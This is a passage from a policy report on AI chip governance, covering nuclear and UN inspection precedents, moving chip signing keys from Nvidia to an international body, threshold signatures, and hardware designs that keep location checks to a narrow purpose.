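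Unlike most of this equipment, the most advanced AI chips come from very few companies, so a customer who objects to a vendor's powers may have no good alternative. An American homeowner can buy another brand of inverter, but a cloud company that gives up Nvidia may have to accept slower chips and rewrite its software. The small number of vendors makes it easier for each one to impose a new use of its powers. It also gives regulators fewer companies to watch.

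AI chip buyers are mostly large companies and governments, which can hire lawyers and engineers, as Nayara and the Polish workshop did. Unlike homeowners, they may be able to negotiate limits before they buy. But a cloud company's customers are more like the inverter owners, since they have no contract with the chip vendor.

AI chips also become obsolete much faster than jets or trains. A government that buys F-35s depends on American support for decades, while a data centre might replace a quarter of its chips each year. Customers who lose trust in a vendor can therefore switch fairly quickly if another supplier has good enough chips. Rapid replacement also lets the vendor regularly add new restrictions by building them into the next generation, without changing any chip it has already sold.

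## Whether monitoring systems have changed purpose or owner and kept trust

Three older monitoring systems help test the claim that a rival will never accept evidence from a system that Washington first imposed for its own ends. International nuclear inspection grew partly out of checks that the United States attached to its exports. UN weapons inspection in Iraq had an international mandate from the start, but American intelligence services used it for their own purposes. Members of the network that detects nuclear tests agreed to use it for tsunami warning as well.

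### Nuclear checks that began as export conditions

In December 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to help other countries develop civilian nuclear energy. The agreements that followed let the United States check that nobody was using its reactors and fuel to make weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, combined records, reports and visits by American inspectors.

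US officials meant this to be temporary. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in hearings that from 1956 the agreements included a clause on consulting about a handover to an international agency (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but for several years it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", in the words of David Fischer, one of its senior officials.

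The IAEA did not adopt its first safeguards rules until January 1961, over Indian and Soviet opposition, and they covered only small reactors. According to Fischer, who later wrote the agency's official history, Soviet officials were then calling safeguards a capitalist spider's web meant to hold back developing countries. Japan, which had volunteered for IAEA checks on its American supplies in 1958, signed the first transfer agreement in September 1963, almost ten years after Eisenhower's announcement.

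A transfer worked like this:

1. The United States and its customer asked the IAEA to take over the checks in their existing agreement.
2. The three parties drew up a trilateral agreement that followed the IAEA's own rules, and the agency's board approved it.
3. The agency received an inventory of the equipment and material to be checked. Israel's agreement took effect in June 1966, when the agency accepted this list, according to the IAEA's *The Texts of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (1966).
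4. IAEA inspectors took over from the Americans. A formula based on the amount of nuclear material set how often they could visit.

The customer could keep buying from the United States. Israel had planned to get its fuel through the IAEA as well, but changed its mind and transferred only the safeguards.

### Who resisted, and why they gave in

According to Fischer, every customer except Japan at first objected strongly to the change. They apparently preferred American inspectors, who were on friendly terms with them, to strangers who might come from a hostile country. Israel reportedly feared that unfriendly officials in the agency would embarrass it by proposing one unacceptable inspector after another. Many governments also worried about commercial espionage.

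The IAEA partly addressed these fears. Its inspectors had to be full-time employees, not officials on loan from governments, and a country could refuse any of them. By 1965 the inspectors included an American, a Russian, a Hungarian, a Pakistani and an Argentinian. The United States did not expect to receive full reports on the reactors it had supplied, although it had a seat on the agency's board.

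American leverage probably mattered more. Many agreements were about to expire, and the customer countries still needed American fuel. Seaborg told Congress that the United States would agree only to short extensions while it was persuading a country to accept IAEA safeguards. Israel got a nine-month extension in 1964, then a ten-year one once it had accepted the safeguards. By April 1965 the United States had concluded agreements with 12 countries to transfer safeguards to the IAEA.

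In 1958 the United States made a large exception for its Western European allies by letting Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six European countries, run its own inspections. This strengthened European institutions, as the State Department wanted, but it kept IAEA safeguards out of most of Western Europe until 1978. Fischer thinks the exception also removed any Soviet incentive to help build the IAEA's system, because the agency would not be inspecting West Germany, the country the Soviet Union distrusted most.

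The Soviet Union nevertheless changed sides in June 1963 and voted to extend safeguards to reactors of any size. Better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China towards a bomb may have contributed. But Fischer has no doubt that the main cause was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Moscow had decided that stronger international safeguards would serve its interests, even though it could not be sure they would ever apply in West Germany.

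This is good evidence that a rival can come to support a system with American origins, although by then the system was no longer very American. The IAEA's board had written its own rules, and a working group with members from 23 countries, including the leading nuclear powers, rewrote them in 1964 and early 1965. The Soviet Union was also endorsing inspections of other countries. In 1965 John Conway, the congressional committee's executive director, asked how many inspections had taken place behind the Iron Curtain and was told there had been none.

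### What the United States opened at home

From 1962 the United States let the IAEA inspect four of its own civilian reactors, partly to give the agency practice and to show that inspections were tolerable. In 1964 it added Yankee, a power station in Massachusetts that could produce more than 100 kg of plutonium a year. By May 1965 the agency had carried out 23 inspections at these five reactors. Two of the three inspections at Yankee were unannounced, and for one of them a single Argentinian inspector arrived in the morning.

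No other country had volunteered a reactor by then. Congressman William Bates complained at the hearing that he would like "a little quid pro quo".

A larger offer followed during negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Some of those countries feared inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to the agency, except those of direct national security significance. The resulting agreement came into force in December 1980, according to DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary from a Pentagon programme that prepares American sites for inspections.

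The United States could withdraw a site from the list if the site became important to national security. The offer therefore reassured commercial competitors but revealed nothing about American weapons.

### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq accepted the commission's inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire.

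UNSCOM could not gather secret intelligence itself. It relied on governments, and took information from any UN member willing to help, including Israel, according to The Washington Institute, a US think tank. In August 1998 Scott Ritter, an American inspector, resigned and accused Washington of obstructing inspections. In January 1999 American newspapers reported a more damaging accusation, that the United States had been using UNSCOM to spy.

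Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post on 6 January that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence the US used in its efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* noted a conflicting Los Angeles Times report that Annan had told senior staff he knew nothing of such activities.

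American officials then admitted that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors, but said it was only a by-product of their work and denied any joint effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein (Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). The next day, Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, described how some of it was collected. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial equipment that picked up the coded radio messages of Saddam's security forces. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis.

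Gellman (1999) reported in March that, in a separate operation, American agents had worked undercover in the inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. UNSCOM neither approved this operation nor benefited from it. Technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed and operated, to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* stressed that this operation, unlike the radio interception, had nothing to do with finding banned weapons.

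The administration had confirmed the radio interception but never the hidden antennas. White House spokesman David Leavy said everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, and would not discuss whether it had acted without UNSCOM's knowledge (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). The more serious accusation therefore rests on unnamed officials and classified documents.

### UNSCOM's replacement

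Arms Control Today said the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. Inspections had already broken down before the reports appeared. Iraq had repeatedly stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British bombing began. But the reports made Iraq's long-standing accusation that UNSCOM was spying much harder to dismiss, which made it harder to send UNSCOM back.

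In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC through Resolution 1284. UNMOVIC employed its inspectors as UN staff, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM many of its people. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

These changes dealt with the problem directly, but they did not win over Iraq. China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained on the resolution, and Iraq refused to admit the inspectors until November 2002, when it faced the threat of war. The inspectors left in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion. Better rules may have made UNMOVIC more trustworthy, but it's hard to separate their effect from the effect of American troops gathering nearby.

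### From nuclear tests to tsunamis

Although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, the countries that signed it have built most of a planned network of more than 300 monitoring stations. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. Host countries operate the stations and send the data to a commission in Vienna, which shares it with all members.

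Instruments that detect underground explosions can also record earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 220,000 people, the members agreed to send data to tsunami warning centres as a trial. In 2006 they approved permanent arrangements, and centres in countries including Japan, Indonesia, Australia and the United States have since signed up. This changed only who received the data, and the stations needed no new function.

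The case shows that members can openly give a monitoring system a second purpose without abandoning the first. However, it is an easy test because hardly anyone loses from a tsunami warning. The network was also international from the beginning, so the case is little evidence of whether a system started by one country can overcome that origin.

### The conditions that differed

| | Nuclear safeguards | UNSCOM | Test-ban network |
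|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to the change | Yes, under pressure from the supplier | No | Yes, from the members together |
| Openness | Published agreements | Secret from Iraq and, reportedly, partly from UNSCOM | An open decision |
| Reciprocity | A few American civilian reactors at first | None | Members host stations and share the data |
| Who employed the inspectors | The IAEA | Governments, in many cases | Host countries run the stations; the commission employs the analysts |
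| Benefit to the monitored | Reactors and fuel | The prospect of an end to sanctions | Faster tsunami warnings |

Nuclear safeguards survived their unilateral origin, while UNSCOM lost trust even though it had an international mandate. The nuclear case also suggests that a monitoring system can grow without enthusiastic consent. Most customers accepted the IAEA because they wanted American fuel, yet by June 1970 the agency's board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 countries.

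But three cases cannot show which condition matters most, because the conditions changed together. UNSCOM lacked consent, openness and reciprocity, and Iraq was a defeated enemy that might have obstructed even honest inspectors. The cases are also well known because something notable happened, so they don't show how often such changes succeed. Continued membership does not prove trust either, since a country that badly needs fuel may put up with inspectors it suspects.

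### How far the conditions carry over to chips

Proposals for AI treaties often cite nuclear governance as a precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the models for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari describes a staged route from domestic rules to a treaty and compares it to nuclear governance, which Ansari says began with agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

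Nuclear safeguards began with agreements between a supplier and customers that depended on it. The United States and the Soviet Union later cooperated on inspecting other countries. A chip treaty between the United States and China would have to start with the two main rivals inspecting each other's most important sites, which nuclear safeguards largely avoided.

Consent should be easiest to get from countries that depend on American chips. Nvidia's tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds uses much the same leverage as the fuel agreements did, and Washington could later require buyers to accept an international inspector as a condition of supply. It could prepare now by adding to its export terms a clause on consulting about a handover, as it did with nuclear exports in 1956. Some customers might resist for the same reason as in the 1960s. A Malaysian cloud company, for example, may prefer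 inspection by a supplier it knows to inspection by an international team with members from rival countries.

This leverage is much weaker against China, which is building its own chip supply. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in important areas and another that recent Chinese chips are approaching parity with Western designs. If the second is closer to the truth, the United States may have little to offer China by the time they negotiate. Seaborg raised a similar problem in 1965, warning that international safeguards were becoming more urgent as countries other than the United States began to supply nuclear technology.

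The nuclear precedent is weakest on reciprocity. The NPT allowed the United States to keep its weapons and to exclude sites important to national security from inspection. A limit on AI training would apply to American developers too, and the same chips can serve a commercial developer or an army. If Washington could exempt even one large data centre, a forbidden training run could take place there. Opening a few ordinary data centres, as the United States opened the Yankee nuclear plant, would help to train inspectors, but Beijing would learn little about what the leading American companies were doing.

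**Benefit to the monitored** gives some reason for optimism. The Soviet Union came to support safeguards because it feared what West Germany might do without them. Chinese officials might support a system that revealed what American developers were doing, even if its first version had been funded for export control. In return, they would have to accept inspections of Chinese developers, a larger concession than Moscow made in 1963.

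**Openness and the choice of inspectors** would be harder to guarantee with chips than with people. If a country refused an IAEA inspector it suspected, the agency could send someone else. Replacing the firmware in a million chips would be harder. Even with neutral staff, an international body that relied on American chips and landmark servers would depend on one member's equipment, as UNSCOM did. According to Gellman's sources, UNSCOM did not know that antennas were hidden in that equipment.

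None of the three systems could switch anything off, either. As Ansari points out, the IAEA cannot remotely disable a nuclear plant. Countries that accepted its inspectors gave up information and some privacy, but their reactors kept running even during a dispute. The precedents are therefore more relevant to location checks and metering than to operating licences, which would let the verifier switch chips off.

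## Moving keys and verification authority from vendors to an international body

When the IAEA took over safeguards from the United States, its inspectors replaced the American ones. Verification of AI chips is harder to hand over, because whoever holds Nvidia's signing keys can keep approving chips and firmware after the inspectors change. An international body would have to take over each of Nvidia's roles, duplicate it or do without it.

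### Who holds the keys today

| What would have to move | Who holds it today | What can change for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Root key for chip identities | Nvidia | Verifiers can trust a different root, but each chip keeps its fused secret |
| Firmware signing key | Nvidia | The firmware can change, but probably not the key that the earliest start-up code trusts |
| Checking service | Nvidia, or others using Nvidia's data | Everything |
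| Registry | Nvidia and resellers have sales records; Commerce may build a record of exports | Everything, once somebody finds the chips |
| Authority to judge results | Whoever relies on them; for exports, Commerce | Everything, by law or treaty |

An international body would need to take over more than the root key. Nvidia (2026) describes the chain of keys for its switch trays, which connect the GPUs in a rack. An internal service manages the root key, Nvidia's headquarters holds the key one level down, and each factory has its own authority that certifies devices directly. GPU certificates have similar levels, so Nvidia may divide those keys in the same way. If the factories kept their keys, they could still approve false identities.

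Nvidia can also withdraw approval from a driver or firmware version, and customers must then switch to another version, according to its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. The privacy notice for Nvidia's cloud service says that the company collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. If treaty inspectors used that service, an American company could see which chips they were checking.

### What an update can change

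Nobody can change the identity key fused into an H100 or the first code it runs at startup. But Gu and colleagues found that other firmware usually comes with driver releases, and that the chip runs it only if Nvidia has signed it. Nvidia could therefore add functions to an H100 it sold years ago, while an international body would need Nvidia's signature to do the same.

Nvidia could issue an update that made the chip require a second signature, from the international body, on later firmware. But if the chip's permanent code still accepted Nvidia's signature alone, Nvidia could replace that update with one that removed the requirement. Making the requirement permanent would probably take new chips.

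Other chips have a similar division. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes an AI chip with a permanent first loader and a replaceable second one. The chip's basic identity stays the same, but the keys it derives from its firmware change whenever the firmware does, so verifiers can detect a firmware change but cannot prevent it.

Nvidia introduced the built-in root of trust and measured start-up with the H100 generation. Older chips lack these features, so inspectors would have to examine A100s physically to register them.

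### Reading results, checking them and co-signing

The easiest arrangement would be for the international body to read Nvidia's verification results. Nvidia's cloud service signs each result, so the body could confirm that it came from Nvidia. This could begin almost at once and might satisfy an American regulator, but Beijing would have to trust Nvidia that the results were correct.

The body could instead run its own verifier, but it would still depend partly on the vendor. Intel offers a service that attests Nvidia GPUs, normally by forwarding the evidence to Nvidia (Intel, 2026). Intel also has a local verifier that compares the evidence with approved fingerprints itself, but it gets those fingerprints and the certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes another product that stores copies of this data at the customer's site, even one with no internet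 connection, but the customer needs an agreement with Nvidia.

Stored copies also go out of date. In a sample result that Intel published, the GPU's certificates expire on 31 December 9999, but those for the approved fingerprints expire in late 2027. The body could ignore the expiry dates and keep its own list of approved firmware. To know what the firmware did, the body's reviewers would need the source code, and would have to compile it themselves and get a fingerprint that matched the approved one.

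With co-signing, verifiers would accept a firmware version only if both Nvidia and the international body had approved its fingerprint. This needs no change to the chips. An owner could still run a version that only Nvidia had signed, but the chip's report would reveal it.

Neither a second verifier nor co-signing solves the problem of false identities. Suppose the US government ordered Nvidia to certify a device that imitated an H100. The device could respond to inspectors' checks from a declared data centre while the real chip ran somewhere else. Every verifier that trusted Nvidia's root key would accept the responses.

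### Enrolling chips under a new root

A new root key would deal with this for chips that inspectors have already seen. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, has drafted a way for someone other than the vendor to certify a device's identity. The draft's contributors include employees of Nvidia, AMD and Google. They had companies' own data centres in mind, but a treaty body could adapt the procedure:

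1. Inspectors send the chip a fresh random number and ask for the public half of its identity key.
2. The chip signs its reply with a key that Nvidia has already certified. The inspectors check Nvidia's certificate and look for other evidence that the chip is genuine.
3. The body issues a new certificate for the chip's key, signed with the body's own root key.
4. From then on, treaty verifiers trust the body's root key and ignore Nvidia's.

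The international body has to trust Nvidia's certificates only on the day of enrolment. If someone stole or misused Nvidia's root key a year later, they could not add false chips to the treaty's list. One chip can also hold certificates from several organisations, so Nvidia's customers could keep using Nvidia's.

Inspectors could also use a chip's timing as evidence. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* identifies individual GPUs by small differences in how quickly they access their memory, without using any vendor key. The method is meant for a tenant using a consumer card, so inspectors would need to test whether it works on data-centre chips whose owners want to deceive them.

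The body could also certify a key that depends on the chip's firmware. If the owner changed the firmware, the key would not match the certificate until the owner restored the approved version. This would let the body detect unapproved firmware without holding the signing key, though it would have to re-enrol every chip after each legitimate update.

The draft is unfinished, and its section on installing the new certificates is mostly blank. Nvidia says the separate security chips in some of its systems do not support certificates from anyone else. This may not matter much, because certificates are not secret and the international body could keep them in its own database without changing the chips.

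The secret fused into each chip is a more serious problem. If a factory kept a record of it, someone with that record could imitate the chip even after enrolment. Caliptra, an open design for a chip's security section, lets the owner add a second secret, unknown to the factory, after delivery. Gu and colleagues describe no such step for the H100.

### Making new chips under joint inspection

Manufacturers could build the body's key into the permanent start-up code of future chips, but rivals would have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking some of the factory's machines to the agreed design, so that only the body's representative could authorise changes. Each major bloc would keep staff on site. The factory would send chips to randomly chosen testing centres, and inspectors would examine perhaps one chip in 1,000 in great detail.

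If a cheat slipped n altered chips into production, the chance that at least one of them would be in the sample is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of sampling at least one altered chip is about 10% if there are 100 of them, 63% if there are 1,000, and over 99.9% if there are 10,000. Sampling would therefore work well against a secret training cluster but poorly against a few chips meant for stealing a model. Inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration.

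Rival blocs could each supply a security processor instead of sharing a design. The device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to compromise it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. But either bloc's processor could also stop the chip by producing a different output.

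### Three signatures out of five

A body with its own root key has to decide who can use it. A threshold signature is valid only if at least k of n key holders take part. For three of five, the secret key s can be the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis:

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Each holder has one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and so reveal s. Two points fit curves with every possible value of s, so two holders learn nothing about it. To sign, three holders each produce a partial signature. They combine these without ever assembling s, and verifiers see one ordinary signature.

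If one party drew the curve, it would know s. Instead, each of the five can draw its own curve and give the others points on it. The shared key is then the sum of the five secrets, so no party knows it.

Suppose the holders are the United States, China, India, Brazil and Switzerland, and a signature requires any three of them, which allows ten possible groups. India, Brazil and Switzerland could then approve new firmware that both the United States and China opposed. If k of n holders must sign, blocking a signature takes n − k + 1 refusals. Here that is three, so the United States and China could not block the firmware even if they acted together.

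| Rule | Smallest groups that can sign | Can the US or China block alone? | Can they block together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | 10 | No | No |
| Any four of five | 5 | No | Yes |
| Three of five, including both the US and China | 3 | Yes | Yes |

Neither rival would likely accept a rule that let others outvote it on its own security, so the last rule is the most realistic. But a dispute or the loss of one key share could then prevent the body from enrolling chips or approving urgent security fixes. Existing certificates should therefore stay valid during a dispute, so that a refusal delays changes without disabling anything. Updating the rules on a programmable platform would raise the same problem with higher stakes.

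### The copy that nobody can rule out

The international body would do better to create a new root key jointly and stop trusting Nvidia's than to take over the existing one. Even if Nvidia handed over its key in front of witnesses and destroyed the equipment that had held it, it could not prove that no other copy existed, because copying a key leaves no mark on the original. Splitting the existing key among five states would not solve this, since anyone with a complete copy could still sign without them.

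Authority over chip identities can move to an international body because verifiers choose which root key to trust, but chips already sold would go on accepting firmware signed by Nvidia. Suppose an American agency had a copy of the firmware key and signed a version that undercounted training operations. The chip should report an unfamiliar fingerprint, which inspectors would notice, unless the hardware had a hidden way to report the approved fingerprint while running different firmware.

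Outsiders have little chance of ruling that out on today's chips. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, the internal settings through which software manages the chip. With confidential computing switched on, 1,042 of about four million fields still returned values, and no public documentation explains what each one does. The fields may well be harmless, and the researchers asked Nvidia only to explain them.

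Publishing a design may not prove that it has no hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, an American random number generation standard that the National Security Agency is suspected of weakening. Whoever chose two of its constants could have picked them so that they could predict its output. Everyone could read the standard, but nobody could prove that its designers had not done this. Negotiators can reduce this risk by choosing such details together, though only for a new design.

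### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Since 2010 a root key has let resolvers, the computers that look up these names, detect forged answers. ICANN, a non-profit founded in 1998, manages the key (ICANN, 2026).

ICANN keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) pictures a ceremony that staff held at one of them, in El Segundo, California. Volunteers from several countries hold the credentials for the devices. Each site has seven of these volunteers, and at least three must attend to activate a device. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies. The volunteers share control of access, but this is not a threshold signature, because each device contains the complete key. Witnesses did watch the key being created, and nobody outside Nvidia can say that about Nvidia's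 keys.

Control over the DNS root changed without any change of key. The US Commerce Department had overseen ICANN's management of the root under a contract, which it let expire on 1 October 2016. It had insisted that no government or intergovernmental organisation take its place. The 2010 signing key stayed in use for two more years, the equipment stayed in the United States, and ICANN remained subject to American law. This was enough for an address system that everyone wanted to keep working, but a rival country checking on American AI developers would probably want more than a change in oversight.

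Replacing the key took longer than planned both times:

- **2016 to 2018.** ICANN created a new key in 2016 and planned to start using it in October 2017. It postponed the switch after data suggested that many resolvers did not yet trust the new key, although the data were hard to interpret. The switch succeeded on 11 October 2018.
- **2020 to 2024.** The pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling to ceremonies. ICANN created another key in 2023 but abandoned it because the devices that held it were nearing the end of their supported life. It created the present key in 2024.
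- **2025 to 2027.** ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. It plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027.

Before the latest key switch, Wessels and Arends described the process as smooth and predictable in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. ICANN reported on 15 October that it had finished the switch as planned but was looking into reports that some systems had been affected (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026)).

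Resolvers can adopt a new root key automatically after seeing it for 30 days. In July ICANN said that more than 95% of the resolvers that report such data had done so. The same success rate would leave a dangerous gap in a chip treaty. If 5% of a million chips missed the change, those 50,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Resolver operators also want the update to work, whereas a government that meant to cheat would welcome an excuse for having chips that missed it.

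### The Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot is a closer technical parallel because it depends on keys stored in hardware that people already own. Before a personal computer's operating system starts, Secure Boot checks that the start-up software has a trusted signature. Most Windows computers relied on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Two of the main ones expired in June 2026 and another in October.

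Microsoft issued replacements in 2023 and delivered them mainly through Windows updates. But the computer's manufacturer holds a higher key and has to approve any change to the list of parties that can update the trusted certificates. Microsoft therefore needed signed approvals from many manufacturers, and some computers needed new firmware from their manufacturers first.

Microsoft said that computers that missed the change would still start and work but would not get some later security fixes for the start-up process. Those most at risk were older machines that no longer received Windows updates or manufacturer support.

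Microsoft and the manufacturers had years of notice, cooperated willingly and kept the old and new certificates working side by side. A treaty body might have none of these advantages with Nvidia's chips. It would also need to remove the old key holder's power, which Microsoft did not attempt. Microsoft issued both sets of certificates, so nobody had to check whether it had kept the old keys.

### What would suit rivals

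The United States and China would probably do best to enrol existing chips under a new root key that they create jointly and that neither can use without the other. Each government would run its own verifier on the same signed reports and reach its own conclusions. They would need a single authority only if the result decided whether a chip could run, which rivals have good reason to avoid.

This would not protect them against hidden functions in the hardware, so they would still need physical inspections and intelligence. In the longer term they could switch to chips made under joint inspection, or to devices with a security processor from each side. Allies who already trust Nvidia could settle for co-signing or a second verifier.

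The United States would have to disclose, or get Nvidia to disclose:

- the firmware's source code and the tools for compiling it;
- the design of the permanent start-up code and the purpose of the undocumented registers;
- how the factories create each chip's secret, and how many identity certificates they have issued, for comparison with the number of chips made;
- where the chips in American data centres are, including those that the government uses.

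Nvidia would object that rivals could copy its work or find flaws to exploit. Reviewers could examine the code at a secure site without taking copies, but they would still learn from it.

China would have to provide the same information about chips made by Huawei and its other manufacturers. It would also have to declare the Nvidia chips in the country, including smuggled ones. Chinese companies would be unlikely to admit to having smuggled chips while American prosecutors were pursuing the people who sold them, so the United States might have to promise not to use the declarations as evidence.

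## Technical designs that hold a feature to a narrow purpose

A shared root key would change who controls a chip feature but not what the feature can do. Engineers can also restrict the feature itself, so that it matters less who controls it. One example is the location-only responder, a small circuit that can only sign replies to a landmark server. Other designs work in software, and some only make a change of purpose harder to hide.

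### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The feature cannot do more, whoever controls it | Somebody gets the same information in another way |
| Hardware | The feature cannot do more without new hardware | The next generation of chips drops the limit |
| Disclosure | The feature cannot do more in secret | Everyone sees the change, but nobody can stop it |
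| Consent | The feature cannot do more unless several parties agree | The parties collude, or one of them puts pressure on the others |

Absolute limits are the strongest, followed by hardware limits. Disclosure and consent are harder to rank. A consent rule can stop a change before it happens, but a vendor and a government could agree to the change in private. A public record gives customers and legislators a chance to object, though it can't block a change by itself.

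### Reporting less

The simplest restriction is to report only a yes or no on whether the chip is in a given region. Someone still has to time the reply, and if the landmark does it, the landmark's operator learns roughly how far away the chip is. Nvidia's version relies on the company's own servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, so Nvidia could learn the times even if it passed on only a yes or no.

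*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a secure device could time the reply itself and report only that it was in a permitted area. Alternatively, the landmark could time the reply while the device delayed its answer. A chip 20 km from the landmark might wait until the round trip took 2 ms, which would show only that it is within 300 km of the landmark. Self-timing is more private but needs a clock that the owner cannot slow down. A clock running at half speed would record a 6 ms round trip as 3 ms.

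A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server could use such a proof to show that it was inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates. The paper is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and says a successor has since replaced the draft. The server gets its coordinates from a mobile network or a satellite navigation receiver. The proof does not verify that these coordinates are correct, so a server whose receiver was fooled by fake GPS signals could still produce a valid proof.

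*Private proofs of when and where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a device to prove that it is in a permitted region, or that it was not near a particular place, without revealing anything more about its location. Verifiers send timed challenges to every place where the device might be. The device answers the challenges for its real location and sends dummy answers for the rest. All the answers are encrypted, so the verifiers see the same pattern wherever the device is. The device commits to its encryption key beforehand, so it cannot change its answers later. The paper mentions proving that a GPU is in an American data centre as a possible use.

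This is still theory, and it assumes perfect clocks and instant computation. It is secure against several cheaters working together only if it uses quantum communication. The privacy also depends on verifiers following the rules, because a verifier that sent a challenge to only one place would learn from the reply whether the device was there.

Proving what a chip computes is much harder than proving which region it is in. Ammann and Dalrymple call zero-knowledge methods "egregiously expensive" for AI work.

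Owners could also start the checks themselves. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Commerce Department periodically ask exporters or chip owners to do this, so officials could not track a chip whenever they liked. IAPS likewise describes location verification as a way for owners to make claims about their chips. But the right to stay silent gives owners little protection if silence has serious consequences. Optional features can also become compulsory, as Fleet Intelligence did for foreign neoclouds within a year.

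### Removing the power to act

A location-only responder cannot stop the chip because it has no connection to the chip's power or clock. Avellar and Grunewald think a less strict version is feasible within about a year. Its firmware would handle the replies through a "limited interface" with the rest of the chip, and the vendor could widen that interface in a later update.

*5G CATS* (2026) takes the opposite approach and builds enforcement into a dedicated chip. It presents this as an advantage over existing location checks, which only produce a report and rely on others to act on it. A buyer who fears sanctions, however, would probably prefer a check without built-in enforcement.

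Using a separate key for each function would limit the damage from a theft or a court order. One key in the chip would sign only location replies, and another only meter readings. The vendor would also approve landmarks and firmware with different keys, so someone who obtained the landmark key could not use it to change the chip's firmware. Separate keys protect buyers much less if one company holds them all.

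A power can also expire unless somebody renews it. To protect the owner, expiry has to end the government's location check and leave the chip running, whereas the expiry of an operating licence takes away the owner's use of the chip. For example, a responder might stop accepting landmarks after three years unless the vendor and a second organisation both signed an extension. If the vendor could extend the period alone, it could do so indefinitely. The responder would also need a reliable clock, because an owner who disliked the checks would want to set the date ahead to end them early.

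### Making changes visible and letting owners refuse them

A vendor could publish a fingerprint of every firmware release in a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. Krishnan and colleagues use the same technique to record location evidence. In their log, each new value c depends on the one before:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, H(entryₙ))

H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing an old entry would change every later value, so anyone who had kept a recent value would notice. With firmware, verifiers would reject any release missing from the log. The log's operator might still show different versions of the log to different customers, so independent observers would have to compare copies.

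A fingerprint identifies a release but does not show what the release does. To check that, reviewers need the source code and a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. Nvidia has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, but Nvidia's own cloud service evaluates the attestation evidence. Customers can therefore see what the agent sends but not everything that happens to the data afterwards. For example, nobody could have learned from the agent's code alone that Nvidia plans to use anonymous fault data from all its customers to improve failure prediction, although this use seems harmless.

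Owners may also want the right to refuse updates. The strongest form of this right would be a chip that installs new firmware only if both the vendor and the owner have signed it. An owner would have to decide before installing an update, because some chips prevent a return to older firmware. H100s appear to have this rollback protection, though according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is probably not secure enough for verifying chip locations under a treaty. Rollback protection is meant to stop a smuggler from restoring a version with a known flaw, but it would also stop an honest owner from undoing an update that added an unwanted kill switch.

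Several parties could also share the power to approve what a chip does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that chips for a joint training run might start only after every party approves the job. This would prevent any one party from misusing the chips, but it would also let any party keep them idle.

| Design | Kind of limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
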